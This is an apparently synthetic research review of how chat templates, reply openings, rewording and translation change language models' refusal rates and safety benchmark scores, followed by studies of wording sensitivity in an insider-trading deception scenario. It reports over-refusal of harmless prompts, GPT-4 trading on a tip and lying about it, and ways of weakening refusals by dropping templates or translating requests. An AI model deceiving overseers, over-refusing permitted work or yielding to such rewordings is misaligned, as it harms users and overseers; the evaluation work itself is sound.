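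They blame mainly the student's template. Their numbers better fit the narrower claim that the increase requires both the student and the teacher to use the chat template, because Gemma's rate stayed at 17–18% when only one of them did and jumped to 51% when both did. They suggest distilling in plain text and serving the model in its chat template, but this too depends on the host applying the template. Qwen 2.5 3B, distilled in plain text, gave harmful responses to 35% of the requests in its chat template and 58% without it. Without the template, the version distilled in it did slightly better, at 54%.

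### Removing the template from an unmodified model

A host can leave out a model's chat template even without fine-tuning the model. In January 2026, a developer reported an informal weekend test of four small open-weight models with and without their templates. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 60% for Gemma 3 1B and from 80% to 40% for Qwen3 1.7B when the template was removed, while SmolLM2 1.7B refused nothing. Gemma still refused most of the requests without its template, so the developer's conclusion that the models' safety relied almost entirely on the template is too strong.

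The test was probably also very small. All the rates are multiples of 20%, which suggests about five or ten prompts. With ten, Gemma's fall would be four changed answers, all in the same direction, and the McNemar test that OpenAI uses in its system card would give p = 0.125. The result justifies little more than running a bigger test.

DeLeeuw (2026), in *BioRefusalAudit*, ran 75 biology prompts through a newer model, Gemma 4 E2B. The model refused 65 with its chat template and none without it. Only 52 of the prompts were hazardous or had both legitimate and harmful uses, so with the template the model must have refused at least 13 of the 23 harmless ones. Removing the template therefore eliminated many over-refusals as well as the refusals a developer would want to keep.

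This was a hackathon project, and the same model also refused nothing when DeLeeuw limited its replies to 80 tokens, so a measured refusal rate can evidently fall to zero for reasons unrelated to the template. An absence of refusals also doesn't mean that the model helped with the requests. In a supplement to *ASCII Attack*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared 640 prompts with and without the template on the larger Gemma 4 31B. Without it, about three-quarters of the responses were degenerate, mostly the same text repeated. Counting refusal phrases showed a 52.5-point effect because repeated text contains no refusals, and two grader models labelled much of the degenerate text unsafe.

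Budathoki and colleagues provide a larger set of measurements, on models from 2024. They ran HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, on three models before any distillation, and removed different parts of the template. The share of harmful responses was:

| Model | Full template | No start or end markers | No role markers | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2% | 16.4% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
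| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.7% | 32.4% | 48.8% | 32.1% |

Every alteration made every model less safe, by 3 to 31 points. Llama was least safe with no template. Gemma and Qwen were less safe with a template missing its role markers than with no template, which matters because a host is probably more likely to get a template slightly wrong than to forget it. On SORRY-Bench, a plain-text format had a smaller effect, 4 to 9 points for the same three models. Automated graders produced all of these rates and may have scored degenerate text as unsafe, which could account for part of the increases.

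The effect also varies in direction between models. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding the template made Llama 3.1 8B safer but raised the rate of harmful responses from Qwen3 4B. Some attackers also manipulate templates on purpose, and *ChatBug* reports that such attacks worked on eight leading models of its time.

Together, the measurements make it likely that a missing or damaged template weakens refusals in many small models, often by 10 points or more. They are poor evidence about larger and newer models. The two tests on Gemma 4 are the most current, but one was done in a weekend and the other produced mostly gibberish.

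### The first words of a reply

The end of a chat template comes immediately before the model's reply, and in some models, such as Qwen-3, it supplies the reply's first tokens. If the opening of a reply strongly affects whether the model refuses, a small change to the end of the template could have a large effect.

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested how the opening of a reply affects what a model writes next. They supplied the first few tokens of each reply to the base version of Olmo-3-7B, which has not been trained to behave as a chatbot, and let it write the rest. The requests came from XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that use similar language.

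When the reply began with "I'm sorry", the model tended to refuse both safe and unsafe requests, sometimes including a question about stopping a Python process. Two other openings used the same word of agreement and differed only in punctuation and spacing, but 42.4% of replies to unsafe requests were harmful with one and 0.2% with the other. The safer opening moved the model towards the more selective behaviour of Olmo's finished chat versions, rather than making it refuse everything.

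Wang and colleagues trace such effects to the training data, and they have causal evidence for this in mathematics. "Okay" often introduces worked reasoning in Olmo's data, and starting a reply with it improves the model's maths. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for one stage of training and retrained the model. When they started its replies with "Chicken", its accuracy on a maths test was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data.

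They did not repeat that experiment for refusals, but instead compared the model's internal activity after each opening with its activity on different kinds of training documents. As expected, the apology moved the activity closer to that for refusal text. But the safe and unsafe versions of the agreeing word both moved it closer to that for worked reasoning, so the comparison doesn't explain why one version produced so many more harmful replies than the other.

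The experiment shows that punctuation at the start of a reply can be enough to change whether a model refuses. This supports Leong and colleagues' idea that refusals depend on the fixed text just before the reply. However, the experiment used a base model, and safety training might make the opening matter less or more in a chat model.

### How templates go wrong by accident

vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, once cut off the end of a template without warning. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened to Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi's files did not declare by name the setting that adds the marker for the assistant's turn. vLLM passes on only the settings that a model's files declare, as a security precaution, so it dropped this one and the string stopped at the end of the user's message. Instead of answering, the model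 continued the conversation as plain text.

An engineer noticed the fault while testing tool calls, the structured requests a model makes to run other software. On 4,000 test requests, Moonshot's own service made 1,286 valid tool calls and vLLM made 218. There were other bugs, including one that turned an empty message into a stray fragment of code in the middle of the prompt. After Moonshot corrected its files, vLLM made about 1,000 valid calls. These figures cover only tool calls, so they don't show whether the model's refusals had changed too, but the missing marker resembles the deletions that made Budathoki and colleagues' models less safe.

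The chat template a developer distributes can itself contain errors. In *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user of gpt-oss-120b lists places where the model's template differs from the format OpenAI published, mostly in how it handles tools.

Other models have no template in their files. Gemma 4 31B gets its template from Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, so a new version of Ollama could change the model's input. Gu and colleagues used two versions and checked whether this explained a discrepancy in their results, but the two templates were identical. However, they recorded the version for only 23% of the responses in their main experiment, and they could not recover the template at all for a model they ran through a hosting company. Another laboratory could try to reproduce their work with the same parameters and prompts and unknowingly use a different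 format.

Serving software can also reject a test request before it reaches the model. *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (2026) found that Ollama checks a setting in the template before passing on a request that involves tools, and that it rejects such requests for some models. A tester who counted these rejections as model failures would be attributing Ollama's behaviour to the model.

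Evaluation programs were slow to support templates. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024), the developers of lm-evaluation-harness were still working on a feature to apply them in early 2024, after many requests from users. The article tested seven chat models with the unfinished version on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. All seven scored higher with their templates. Zephyr-7B gained 39 points, with margins of error of roughly 3 to 4 points. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, had adopted templates by September 2024.

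Because the chat template remains optional in lm-evaluation-harness, someone can run a safety benchmark on a chat model in a format its developer never intended. Official guidance on automated evaluation also warns about misconfigured templates. This error could make a model look less safe than it is in its proper format. But if the model's hosts make the same mistake, the misformatted test more accurately reflects what their customers get.

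### Checks for hosts

Moonshot publishes a test that hosts can run, and the vLLM engineer used an early version of it. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* page, part of the manual for a testing toolkit, the program sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. It checks only whether the model makes a tool call when it should and whether the call is correct.

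The company released a broader version with Kimi K2.6. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, it had found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts, and worried that users couldn't tell a weak model from a badly installed one. The new Kimi Vendor Verifier has six parts:

- a check that the host enforces the right sampling settings
- a quick test of reading text in images
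- a harder test of understanding images
- competition maths, to expose faults in long answers
- tool calls
- a full programming task

None of the six tests covers refusals of harmful or harmless requests. A host could pass them all with a template that weakened the model's safety behaviour but left its other abilities intact.

OpenAI's check for hosts of gpt-oss has the same gap. OpenAI supplies a program that tests tool calls and the structure of responses, and tells hosts to expect no invalid requests and a success rate above 90%. For a fuller check, hosts can compare their scores with OpenAI's on maths and science tests and on HealthBench, a set of health questions. HealthBench is the closest of these to a safety test, but a model can score well on it and still help with fraud.

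Moonshot's method would work well for testing refusals. A developer could send the same harmful and harmless requests to its own service and to a host, and compare the refusal rates. The existing checks take about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, so a few hundred short requests would add little time. Moonshot also gives the makers of serving software early access to its models and plans a public leaderboard of hosts. The leaderboard could include refusal results.

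The comparison would be harder to interpret than one of tool calls. A malformed tool call is wrong, whereas a host may refuse more requests because it has added a safety filter. The developer would need to test the host's model without the filter, or at least know that there was one. The developer would also have to keep some of the requests private, since a host that had seen them all could tune its filter to pass. The check would only cover hosts that wanted to get the template right, not people who run the model on their own machines and deliberately omit the template.

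## The same harmful request in five wordings

Even with the chat template fixed, two people can word the same request very differently. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies, published up to June 2026, of how researchers evaluate language models and their safety. They still considered the effect of such differences on safety scores unproven. They concluded that the large swings in accuracy that Sclar and colleagues had found raise "a testable concern rather than a demonstrated effect" for safety tests.

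In August, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested it. They took 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, HarmBench and AdvBench, and put each into five surface forms. A surface form is one particular wording or language of a request with a fixed intent. The five were:

- the canonical prompt, in the benchmark's own English
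- an English paraphrase, produced by machine translation into a distant language and back
- a Chinese translation
- an English sentence with its noun phrases in Chinese
- an indirect or hypothetical question

They sent all 1,850 prompts to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, with the same system prompt each time.

### The controls

Some earlier experiments asked the tested model to translate or rephrase a request and then respond to it. If the model refuses, nobody can tell whether it refused to reword the request or to answer it. Zhou and colleagues prepared every wording in advance, so each model received identical text. They produced three of the four rewordings with Google Translate and a rule-based program, neither of which refuses harmful text. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the indirect questions, although it was also one of the models tested.

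The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose maker, Anthropic, had no model in the test. It judged separately whether each reply refused the request and whether it gave usable harmful help. It always used the original English request as its reference, so rewording the request did not change the grader's input. One person labelled 185 of the replies without seeing the grader's labels. Agreement between the person and the grader on unsafe compliance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was lower for Chinese (0.82) and mixed-language replies (0.81) than for English ones (0.92). These checks do not rule out errors caused by the grader's instructions.

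Rewording may also make a request milder, in which case a helpful reply could be correct. The grader judged that 92–94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed versions kept the original intent, but only 82.4% of the indirect questions did. Excluding the versions judged to have lost that intent made little difference to the main results. However, automatic checks of intent can be badly wrong. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao et al., 2026) reused the same pool of requests in October, and a different Claude model labelled 24 prompts as having lost their original intent, although all 24 were unaltered copies of the originals.

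The last control measured the noise floor, which is how much results vary when the same prompt is run repeatedly. A format effect has to exceed it. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word, to zero and ran every canonical prompt five times on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's wording differed in 98% of the repeats, but no request changed from safe to unsafe on either model. Zero changes in 370 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

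### Canonical rate, new exposure and union rate

Let y(i, f) equal 1 if a model's reply to request i in form f is unsafe, and 0 otherwise. Form 0 is the canonical prompt, and n is the number of requests. The experiment yields three rates:

- canonical rate: C = (1/n) × Σ y(i, 0)
- new exposure: E = (1/n) × Σ [1 − y(i, 0)] × max y(i, f), with the maximum over the reworded forms only
- union rate: U = (1/n) × Σ max y(i, f), with the maximum over all forms

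C is the rate an ordinary benchmark would report. E is the share of requests that get a safe response in the canonical form but an unsafe one in at least one other form. U is the share that get an unsafe response in at least one form, including the canonical one.

A request with an unsafe canonical reply adds 1 to the sums for C and U and nothing to the sum for E. A request with a safe canonical reply adds nothing to C, and adds the same amount, 0 or 1, to E and U. Adding up all the requests therefore gives:

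U = C + E

GPT-4o-mini responded unsafely to 28 of the 370 requests in their canonical form (C = 7.6%). Another 34 requests (9.2%) got safe responses in that form but unsafe ones in at least one other, which brings the union rate to 16.8%, or 62 requests. The Chinese translation had the highest unsafe rate of any single form, at 13.5%. Compared with the canonical form, 24 responses changed from safe to unsafe in Chinese, and 2 changed from unsafe to safe. The other ten of the 34 additional requests got unsafe responses only in the remaining forms.

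The paper's text appears to give new exposures of 6.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 9.2% for DeepSeek-V3, but its results table has them the other way round. The equation shows that the table is right, since 16.8 − 7.6 = 9.2 for GPT-4o-mini and 25.1 − 18.9 = 6.2 for DeepSeek-V3. The same sums show that E is a share of all 370 requests. As a share of the 342 requests that GPT-4o-mini handled safely in their canonical form, its new exposure would be 9.9%.

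| Model | Canonical rate (C) | Worst single form | New exposure (E) | Union rate (U) | New over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 9.2% | 16.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 5.4% | 20.5% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 13.0% | 27.8% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 6.2% | 25.1% | 18.0% |

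The last column gives the share of a separate set of 250 harmless prompts that a model answered in the canonical form but refused in at least one other form.

### Stable averages, unstable requests

Rewording made little difference to the average rate of unsafe replies, but some differences within individual models were statistically significant. Across the five models, 12.4% of replies to the canonical prompts were unsafe, compared with 12.5% for the Chinese translations and 8–11% for the other three forms. Zhou and colleagues compared each reworded form with the canonical prompt for each model, using the McNemar test that OpenAI uses in its system card. After correcting for 20 tests, they found six significant differences. Unsafe compliance fell in five cases and rose only for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese.

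The other 14 results are weak evidence that wording has no effect. In a typical comparison, only 26 requests changed label, and the test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference if at least 78% of those changes were in the same direction. Its chance was lower if the changes were more evenly split.

The averages also hide changes in opposite directions. Every rewording reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of unsafe replies because more requests became safe than became unsafe, yet this model had the largest new exposure. It refused 38.6% of the requests in some wordings but not in others. For the GPT models, the share was 15–18%. Hua and colleagues had found much the same in tests of accuracy, where the average stayed fairly steady while answers to individual questions changed.

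Responses to harmless prompts were similarly unstable. Zhou and colleagues put the 250 safe prompts of XSTest through the same procedure, and 6–18% of them went from an answer to a refusal in at least one new form. For two of the models, this rate was higher than the rate at which harmful requests went from a refusal to an answer. Zhou and colleagues are cautious about comparing the two rates because the harmful and harmless prompts cover different topics.

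The over-refusal figures for the harmless prompts call for further caution. They have no noise floor, because the repeated runs used only harmful requests. XSTest also relies on words with both a harmless and a violent meaning, such as "kill". A machine translation can use a word with only the violent meaning, which would make refusing the translated question less clearly a mistake.

Some of the apparent safety gains may come from replies being cut short. Zhou and colleagues limited replies to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 English words, and acknowledge that this could cut off an answer before it became harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused requests in Chinese less often than in English (58.6% against 71.4%) but also gave fewer unsafe replies (7.8% against 14.9%). At least a third of its replies to the Chinese prompts were neither refusals nor unsafe. Some of these may have been harmless answers,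 and others may have stopped too early. In the October study, even a limit of 1,024 tokens truncated 10% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies, and the share varied by 6.8 percentage points between forms.

### More forms or more attempts?

A union rate can only stay the same or rise as testers add forms, so a gap between U and C is unsurprising by itself. Zhou and colleagues therefore compare the union with the worst single form instead of the canonical prompt. That gap was 3.3 to 12.9 points, and the confidence interval excluded zero for every model. But the union also can't be lower than the worst single form. Any two forms that fail on different requests will produce a gap, whether the failures differ because of wording or chance.

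Their second answer is that five independent measurements at the observed rates would give unions of 26–58%, well above the actual 12–28%. The forms therefore tend to fail on the same requests, but that doesn't show that wording caused the remaining differences. Repeated runs of a single wording would also tend to fail on the same borderline requests.

Zhou and colleagues measured a noise floor for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 by doing five runs with the wording fixed. They found no new unsafe requests this way, but found 34 and 23, respectively, with five different wordings. For these two models at temperature zero, this is good evidence that the wording of a request can decide whether the model helps. They did not measure a noise floor for the other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which showed the largest effect.

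In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) found more noise after running 876 requests from the same two benchmarks on four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. At temperature zero, 5–12% of the requests received different labels across five runs. Some of these changes were the grader's errors, and Larsen's three labels (refusal, partial compliance and compliance) allow more changes than safe and unsafe do. Even so, the figures are about as large as the new exposures Zhou and colleagues report, so a tester can't assume that the noise floor is zero for an untested model.

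Even at temperature zero, a model can answer the same prompt differently, because the server processes several requests together and the grouping can change the order of its arithmetic. A tiny numerical difference may then change one word and everything after it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that 1.0–4.3% of refusal verdicts changed between runs for this reason. Most of these changes cancelled out in the average rates, but they would not in a union rate, which counts a request as a failure if it fails even once.

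Most people use models at higher temperatures, where the noise grows. In Larsen's tests, the share of requests with changing labels rose to 13–24% at a temperature of 1. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found a similar problem in newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jordan collected prompts that six models had refused, excluding the clearly harmful ones, and sent each four more times at the provider's default settings. Depending on the model, 1.9% to 15.0% of the prompts received both refusals and non-refusals.

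Even without rewording, many requests can get a harmful answer if each is sent enough times. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which each of 50 unchanged requests went to a model 100 times at a temperature of 0.8. An informal check by hand found at least one harmful answer for about 42% of the requests.

Zhou and colleagues argue that their union rate is a lower bound on the rate in real use. That is plausible for the total number of unsafe requests, since randomness adds failures to those that wording causes. But a tester who raised the temperature and tried each of five forms once could not tell whether wording or randomness caused a failure. A fair test would compare the five forms with five runs of the canonical prompt at the same temperature.

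### The choice of forms and requests

The paraphrases, Chinese translations and mixed versions all depend on Google Translate, so they are not independent samples of how people write, and a systematic translation fault could affect all three. Zhou and colleagues checked whether the result depended on this tool. The indirect questions, which did not use it, added 1.1 to 4.6 points to the canonical rate in the three models with reported figures. Without the indirect questions, the union still exceeded the canonical rate for all five models. The effect therefore appears with or without Google Translate, but most of it comes from the translated forms.

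Shared tools could also make the effect look smaller than it is, since similar forms tend to fail on the same requests. Of the requests that failed in at least one of the five forms, testing one form revealed 53% on average, and testing three revealed 85%. A quite different sixth form, such as a message full of slang, could reveal failures on more requests and so lower the share revealed by the first three.

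Chinese is also an easy case, because models learn from a lot of Chinese text. Zhou and colleagues contrast their modest results with a 2023 study by Yong and colleagues, in which translating AdvBench requests into languages with little training data got past GPT-4's refusals about 79% of the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that newer models handle translation better and that earlier work counted some requests that had lost their harmful intent when translated. We can't infer from either explanation how the five models would have behaved in Zulu or Swahili.

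According to the October study, 53 of the 370 requests ask for copyrighted text, and the original sorting put most of these under "physical harm", where they make up about half the category. Copyright requests may account for a disproportionate share of the new exposure, since 89% of them were unstable across runs in Larsen's tests, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of those about self-harm. Reproducing song lyrics when a request is worded one way but not another is a much smaller problem than doing the same with instructions for violence. Zhou and colleagues do not break the new exposure down by topic, so its seriousness is hard to judge.

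### Evidence from two other designs

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, January 2026) used more rewordings of fewer requests. It started with 66 requests that GPT-4.1 had refused and 65 that GPT-4o had refused, all for things such as ransomware notes and malicious code. Heverin calls these requests prompt injections, although they come directly from the user. Heverin wrote 25 variations of each request, which assigned the model a role, changed the amount of detail, added restrictions, or made the request hypothetical or more abstract. Heverin did not adapt the variations to the model's replies, and coded all 3,274 results by hand.

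GPT-4.1 refused 94.7% of the variations and GPT-4o refused 95.6%. But GPT-4.1 gave partial or full help on at least one variation of 31.8% of the original requests, and GPT-4o did so for 27.7%. Heverin kept only requests that the model had refused at the start, so the canonical rate is zero by design and these union rates consist entirely of new exposure.

A minority of the original requests produced most of the failures, and the majority produced none. If every variation sent to GPT-4.1 had had the same independent 5.3% chance of causing a failure, about 74% of the original requests would have produced at least one failure in 25 attempts. The actual figure was less than half of that. What the user asked for also mattered more than how they asked. GPT-4.1 gave at least partial help with 24.0% of the variations on ransomware notes, 9.3% of those on programs that record keystrokes and none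 of those on other malware code.

Heverin's rates isolate the effect of format less well than Zhou and colleagues' do. Asking for a general description instead of working code changes the request itself, and some of the partial help may have been appropriate. Heverin also didn't repeat the unchanged prompts. A request that a model refuses nine times out of ten could easily have entered the study on a refusal and then received help by chance in one of its 25 variations.

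Another researcher put a fixed phrase in front of each request and left the request itself unchanged. The experiment used SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests and nine phrases, including flattery, urgency, a threat, advice to take a deep breath and a demand for expert precision. It covered six open-weight models, two sizes each of gpt-oss, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The researcher ran the test 16 times at a temperature of 0.7 to measure chance variation.

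Only the expert phrase reliably increased compliance, and only in two of the three families. The median rise relative to each model's compliance without a phrase was 40.5% for Qwen and 18.5% for Llama, while gpt-oss complied 30.0% less. A relative rise of 40.5% would take a model from 10% compliance to about 14%. All nine phrases made the gpt-oss models comply less, by 28–41%, including the advice to take a deep breath, which has no bearing on whether a request is acceptable.

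The opposite effects in different families match Zhou and colleagues' finding that no single form is the most dangerous for every model. The expert phrase, though, also asks for a more rigorous answer, so it changes more than the format. The grader, gpt-oss-120b, was also one of the six tested models. Because the results are average rates, they don't show how many requests changed from safe to unsafe.

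SORRY-Bench would allow such a count. *PsychoSafe* (2026) explains that the benchmark includes 19 linguistic variations of its requests, but the paper's main results average over them.

### Results on newer models

The models in the August experiment were old by the time it appeared. The October study by Zhou and colleagues partly fills this gap. It splits each request into two parts, what the user wants the assistant to do and the harmful content itself, and writes each part in English, Chinese or Spanish. The rest of the sentence stays in English, which gives nine versions. The analysis covers 190 requests, none of them about copyright, and allows replies of up to 4,096 tokens. The rates of unsafe compliance were:

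| Model | All English | Range across the other eight versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 0.0–1.1% |
| DeepSeek | 2.1% | 3.7–10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2% | 3.7–11.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 11.1% | 11.6–25.3% |

GPT-5.4-mini hardly varied, so format sensitivity on this scale is not inevitable. For the other three models, English was the safest of the nine versions. In August, by contrast, translating requests or mixing languages left average harmfulness about the same or lower. The longer replies may explain part of the difference, since they give a model more room to become harmful, but the requests, the forms and the grader also changed.

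The October rates are probably somewhat too high. Two people checked a sample of 185 replies and disagreed with six of the 20 "unsafe" labels the main grader had given. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of the harmful requests in every version, but a model that refuses nearly everything will also look stable. The study has only 50 harmless prompts, too few to establish whether GPT-5.4-mini is as consistent on those.

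The paper mainly tests whether it matters which of the two parts is in the foreign language, with the number of translated parts held equal. For Mistral Small 4 in Spanish, this choice changed the refusal rate by 13.7 points, a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for all 12 tests of this kind. For GPT-5.4-mini, the differences were under 2 points in both languages. The paper does not report new exposure or a union rate.

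Research on whole-prompt translation has found that it can make models refuse fewer harmful requests or more harmless ones. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compares two models in English and 11 other languages. One refused 94% of harmful requests in English but only 74% in Turkish, and its refusal rate dropped significantly in nine of the 11 languages. The other refused unsafe prompts about equally often in most languages, but it refused 6.4% of harmless XSTest prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages.

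Claude Opus 5.5, one of the leading models of late 2026, shows signs of the same problem with harmless requests. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) gave models choices between risky options and had to exclude Opus 5.5 from the analysis because it refused so often. The model refused 70% of the scenarios about AI and 33% of those about people. When the choice concerned the model itself, refusals reached 100% in some cases, even where nothing outside the test was at stake. The researchers suspect that the wording caused the refusals, since neither the size of the stakes nor the amount of risk explained the pattern, but they could not confirm this because the safety filter gives no reason for a refusal. The earlier Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused none of the same questions.

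## Deception and honesty tests with reworded prompts

Besides testing whether a model refuses harmful requests, developers test whether it lies, flatters users or breaks rules while carrying out an otherwise legitimate task. These other tests often place the model in a written scenario, which is longer than a direct request and has more details, such as names and punctuation, that can vary without changing the situation.

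### The insider-trading scenario

Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research published one of the best-known scenarios in November 2023. The model acts as an automated trader for a company in danger of bankruptcy. A colleague passes on a tip about an unannounced merger and adds that management would be unhappy about a trade on inside information. In the original experiment, GPT-4 often bought the shares anyway and then hid its reason when questioned. Fortune (2023) reported that Apollo aimed to develop tests that pinpoint when a model is deceiving its users.

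The scenario tests for both an illegal trade and a lie about it, but the later studies that reworded it measured only the trade. They count a run as a violation if the model trades on the tip, and the violation rate is the share of such runs. Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues' *Chat Bankman-Fried*, a Bank of Italy study of similar misconduct, also left out deception. About a year earlier, one member of the team had failed to reproduce even the trading, an early hint that the behaviour depends on details of the set-up.

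Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), of the Aithos Foundation, measured the effect of wording in *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*. They wrote 36 new formulations of the scenario and ran each one 300 times on seven models, at a temperature of 0.7. Some formulations changed only a name or the punctuation, while others rewrote the whole text. GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4 consistently refused to trade. DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-235B often traded, at rates that depended heavily on the formulation. Llama 3.3's highest and lowest rates were 88.7 percentage points apart.

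Changing only the name of the company had a large effect on Llama 3.3:

| Company name | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% |
| WhiteStone Inc (the original) | 77.3% |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% |
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% |

With 300 runs, the margin of error on each rate is at most about 6 percentage points, so chance can't explain these differences. To measure how much the rates vary by chance, Henselmans and Prinzhorn also ran the original scenario in six separate batches of 300. The rates differed far less between these batches than between the reworded versions.

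Rewording the prompts generally had larger effects than changing names or punctuation, but those effects are harder to interpret because some rewordings also changed the facts. In one rewrite, the tip came from "a contact" instead of "a reliable source" and concerned an acquisition instead of a merger. A trader might reasonably give that tip less weight. Changing the company's name gives a trader no reason to do so, so its effect is clearer evidence of format sensitivity.

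Temperature also mattered. In *Low Temperature Evaluations* (2025), Henselmans and Prinzhorn found that DeepSeek and Qwen committed violations in about 3–5% of runs at temperature zero and about 30–50% at 0.7. Mistral's rate fell as the temperature rose. Testers often choose zero to make results reproducible, as Zhou and colleagues did in their August experiment. Here, testing only at zero would have made DeepSeek and Qwen look much safer than they were at 0.7.

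### 200 variants of one prompt

All four models that traded had a higher violation rate on the published wording than on average across the new wordings. This surprised Henselmans and Prinzhorn, who had thought safety training might have made models behave better on such a well-known test. Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* followed up with 200 variants. Fifty were much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. Aithos ran every variant 100 times on each model.

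Llama 2 committed more violations as the prompts got longer, and its rate was similar on the published prompt and on others of the same length. Mistral, Mistral 3, Claude Haiku 3 and Qwen 2 did worst on the published prompt and variants of similar length, and generally did better on much shorter or longer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 had no violations on the published prompt or in 20,000 runs on the variants.

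Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 showed the sharpest changes. Qwen 3's violation rate was almost zero on much shorter variants, about 31% on the published prompt, similar on variants close to it in length, and very low on much longer ones. Llama 3.3's rate was nearly zero on much shorter variants and over 85% on the published prompt, the highest in the study. Its average rate on variants of similar length was lower, but rates varied widely between individual variants.

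Aithos is inconsistent about Llama 3.3's violation rate on much longer prompts. One passage puts it near zero, while others describe it as high and variable. If the second description is right, Llama 3.3 may do worse on long prompts, as Llama 2 does, rather than doing worst near the published prompt.

### Did the published prompt enter the training data?

Aithos suspects contamination, which is the presence of test material in a model's training data. Its hypothesis is that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 learned to refuse insider trading in general, but that exposure to the published scenario made them less likely to refuse in that scenario. The original paper describes a model that trades illegally and lies, so a model trained on that text could learn to continue the scenario in the same way.

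Scheurer and colleagues tried to keep their scenario out of training data by including a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find and exclude documents containing it. This works only if developers filter for the marker, and filtering misses copies of the scenario that omit it.

Contamination could explain the pattern for Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, whose training data extend beyond the scenario's publication. But Claude Haiku 3 also did worst near the published wording, which Aithos says it should not have had access to, so the pattern can occur without contamination. For the older models, Aithos suggests that the published prompt's combination of length, structure and framing is especially likely to produce violations.

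That may not be a coincidence, because researchers who want to show that a behaviour is possible have a reason to keep wording that produces it. If they choose a prompt partly for its high violation rate, changes to it will tend to lower the rate. The same explanation could apply to Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 if wording that worked on GPT-4 also works on them.

Length is also hard to separate from content. A much shorter version must omit some details, perhaps about the pressure on the company or the risk of discovery, and Scheurer and colleagues found that changing such circumstances changes the violation rate. A model may refuse more often on a short variant because the scenario gives it less reason to break the law. Qwen 3's results fit this explanation better than memorisation of the exact text, since its violation rate was about the same on the published prompt and on newly written variants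 of similar length. Llama 3.3 is a better candidate for contamination because its rate was highest on the published prompt.

The most direct test for contamination would be to train two copies of a model, one with the scenario in its training data and one without, and compare them. Wang and colleagues retrained a model on edited data in this way to test the effect of a single word. An easier test would use a new, unpublished scenario with the same four length classes. If Qwen 3 again did worst at medium length, contamination would be a less likely cause.

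Aithos recommends testing with families of equivalent prompts and keeping some of them private. This is good advice whichever explanation is right, because a score on one published prompt can mislead in either direction. Here the published prompt made four models look worse than they did on average, but a model trained to refuse that exact prompt would have looked better.

### Honesty, persuasion and sycophancy across 14 models

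The Aithos results all come from one scenario. In mid-2026, a small team on a training course ran a broader test as a five-day project. They tested 14 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.8, on MASK, a test of honesty; APE, which tests whether a model attempts to persuade the user; and their own test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The team used GPT-4o-mini to write 26 variations of the prompts, including typos, layout changes, different tones and hypothetical framing.

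The team expected more capable models to behave more consistently, and changes of tone or framing to matter more than typos. The results supported neither prediction overall. Most effects varied by model or test. The main exception was hypothetical framing, which consistently increased sycophancy. More capable models were less affected by it, but the weakest Llama models accounted for much of that trend.

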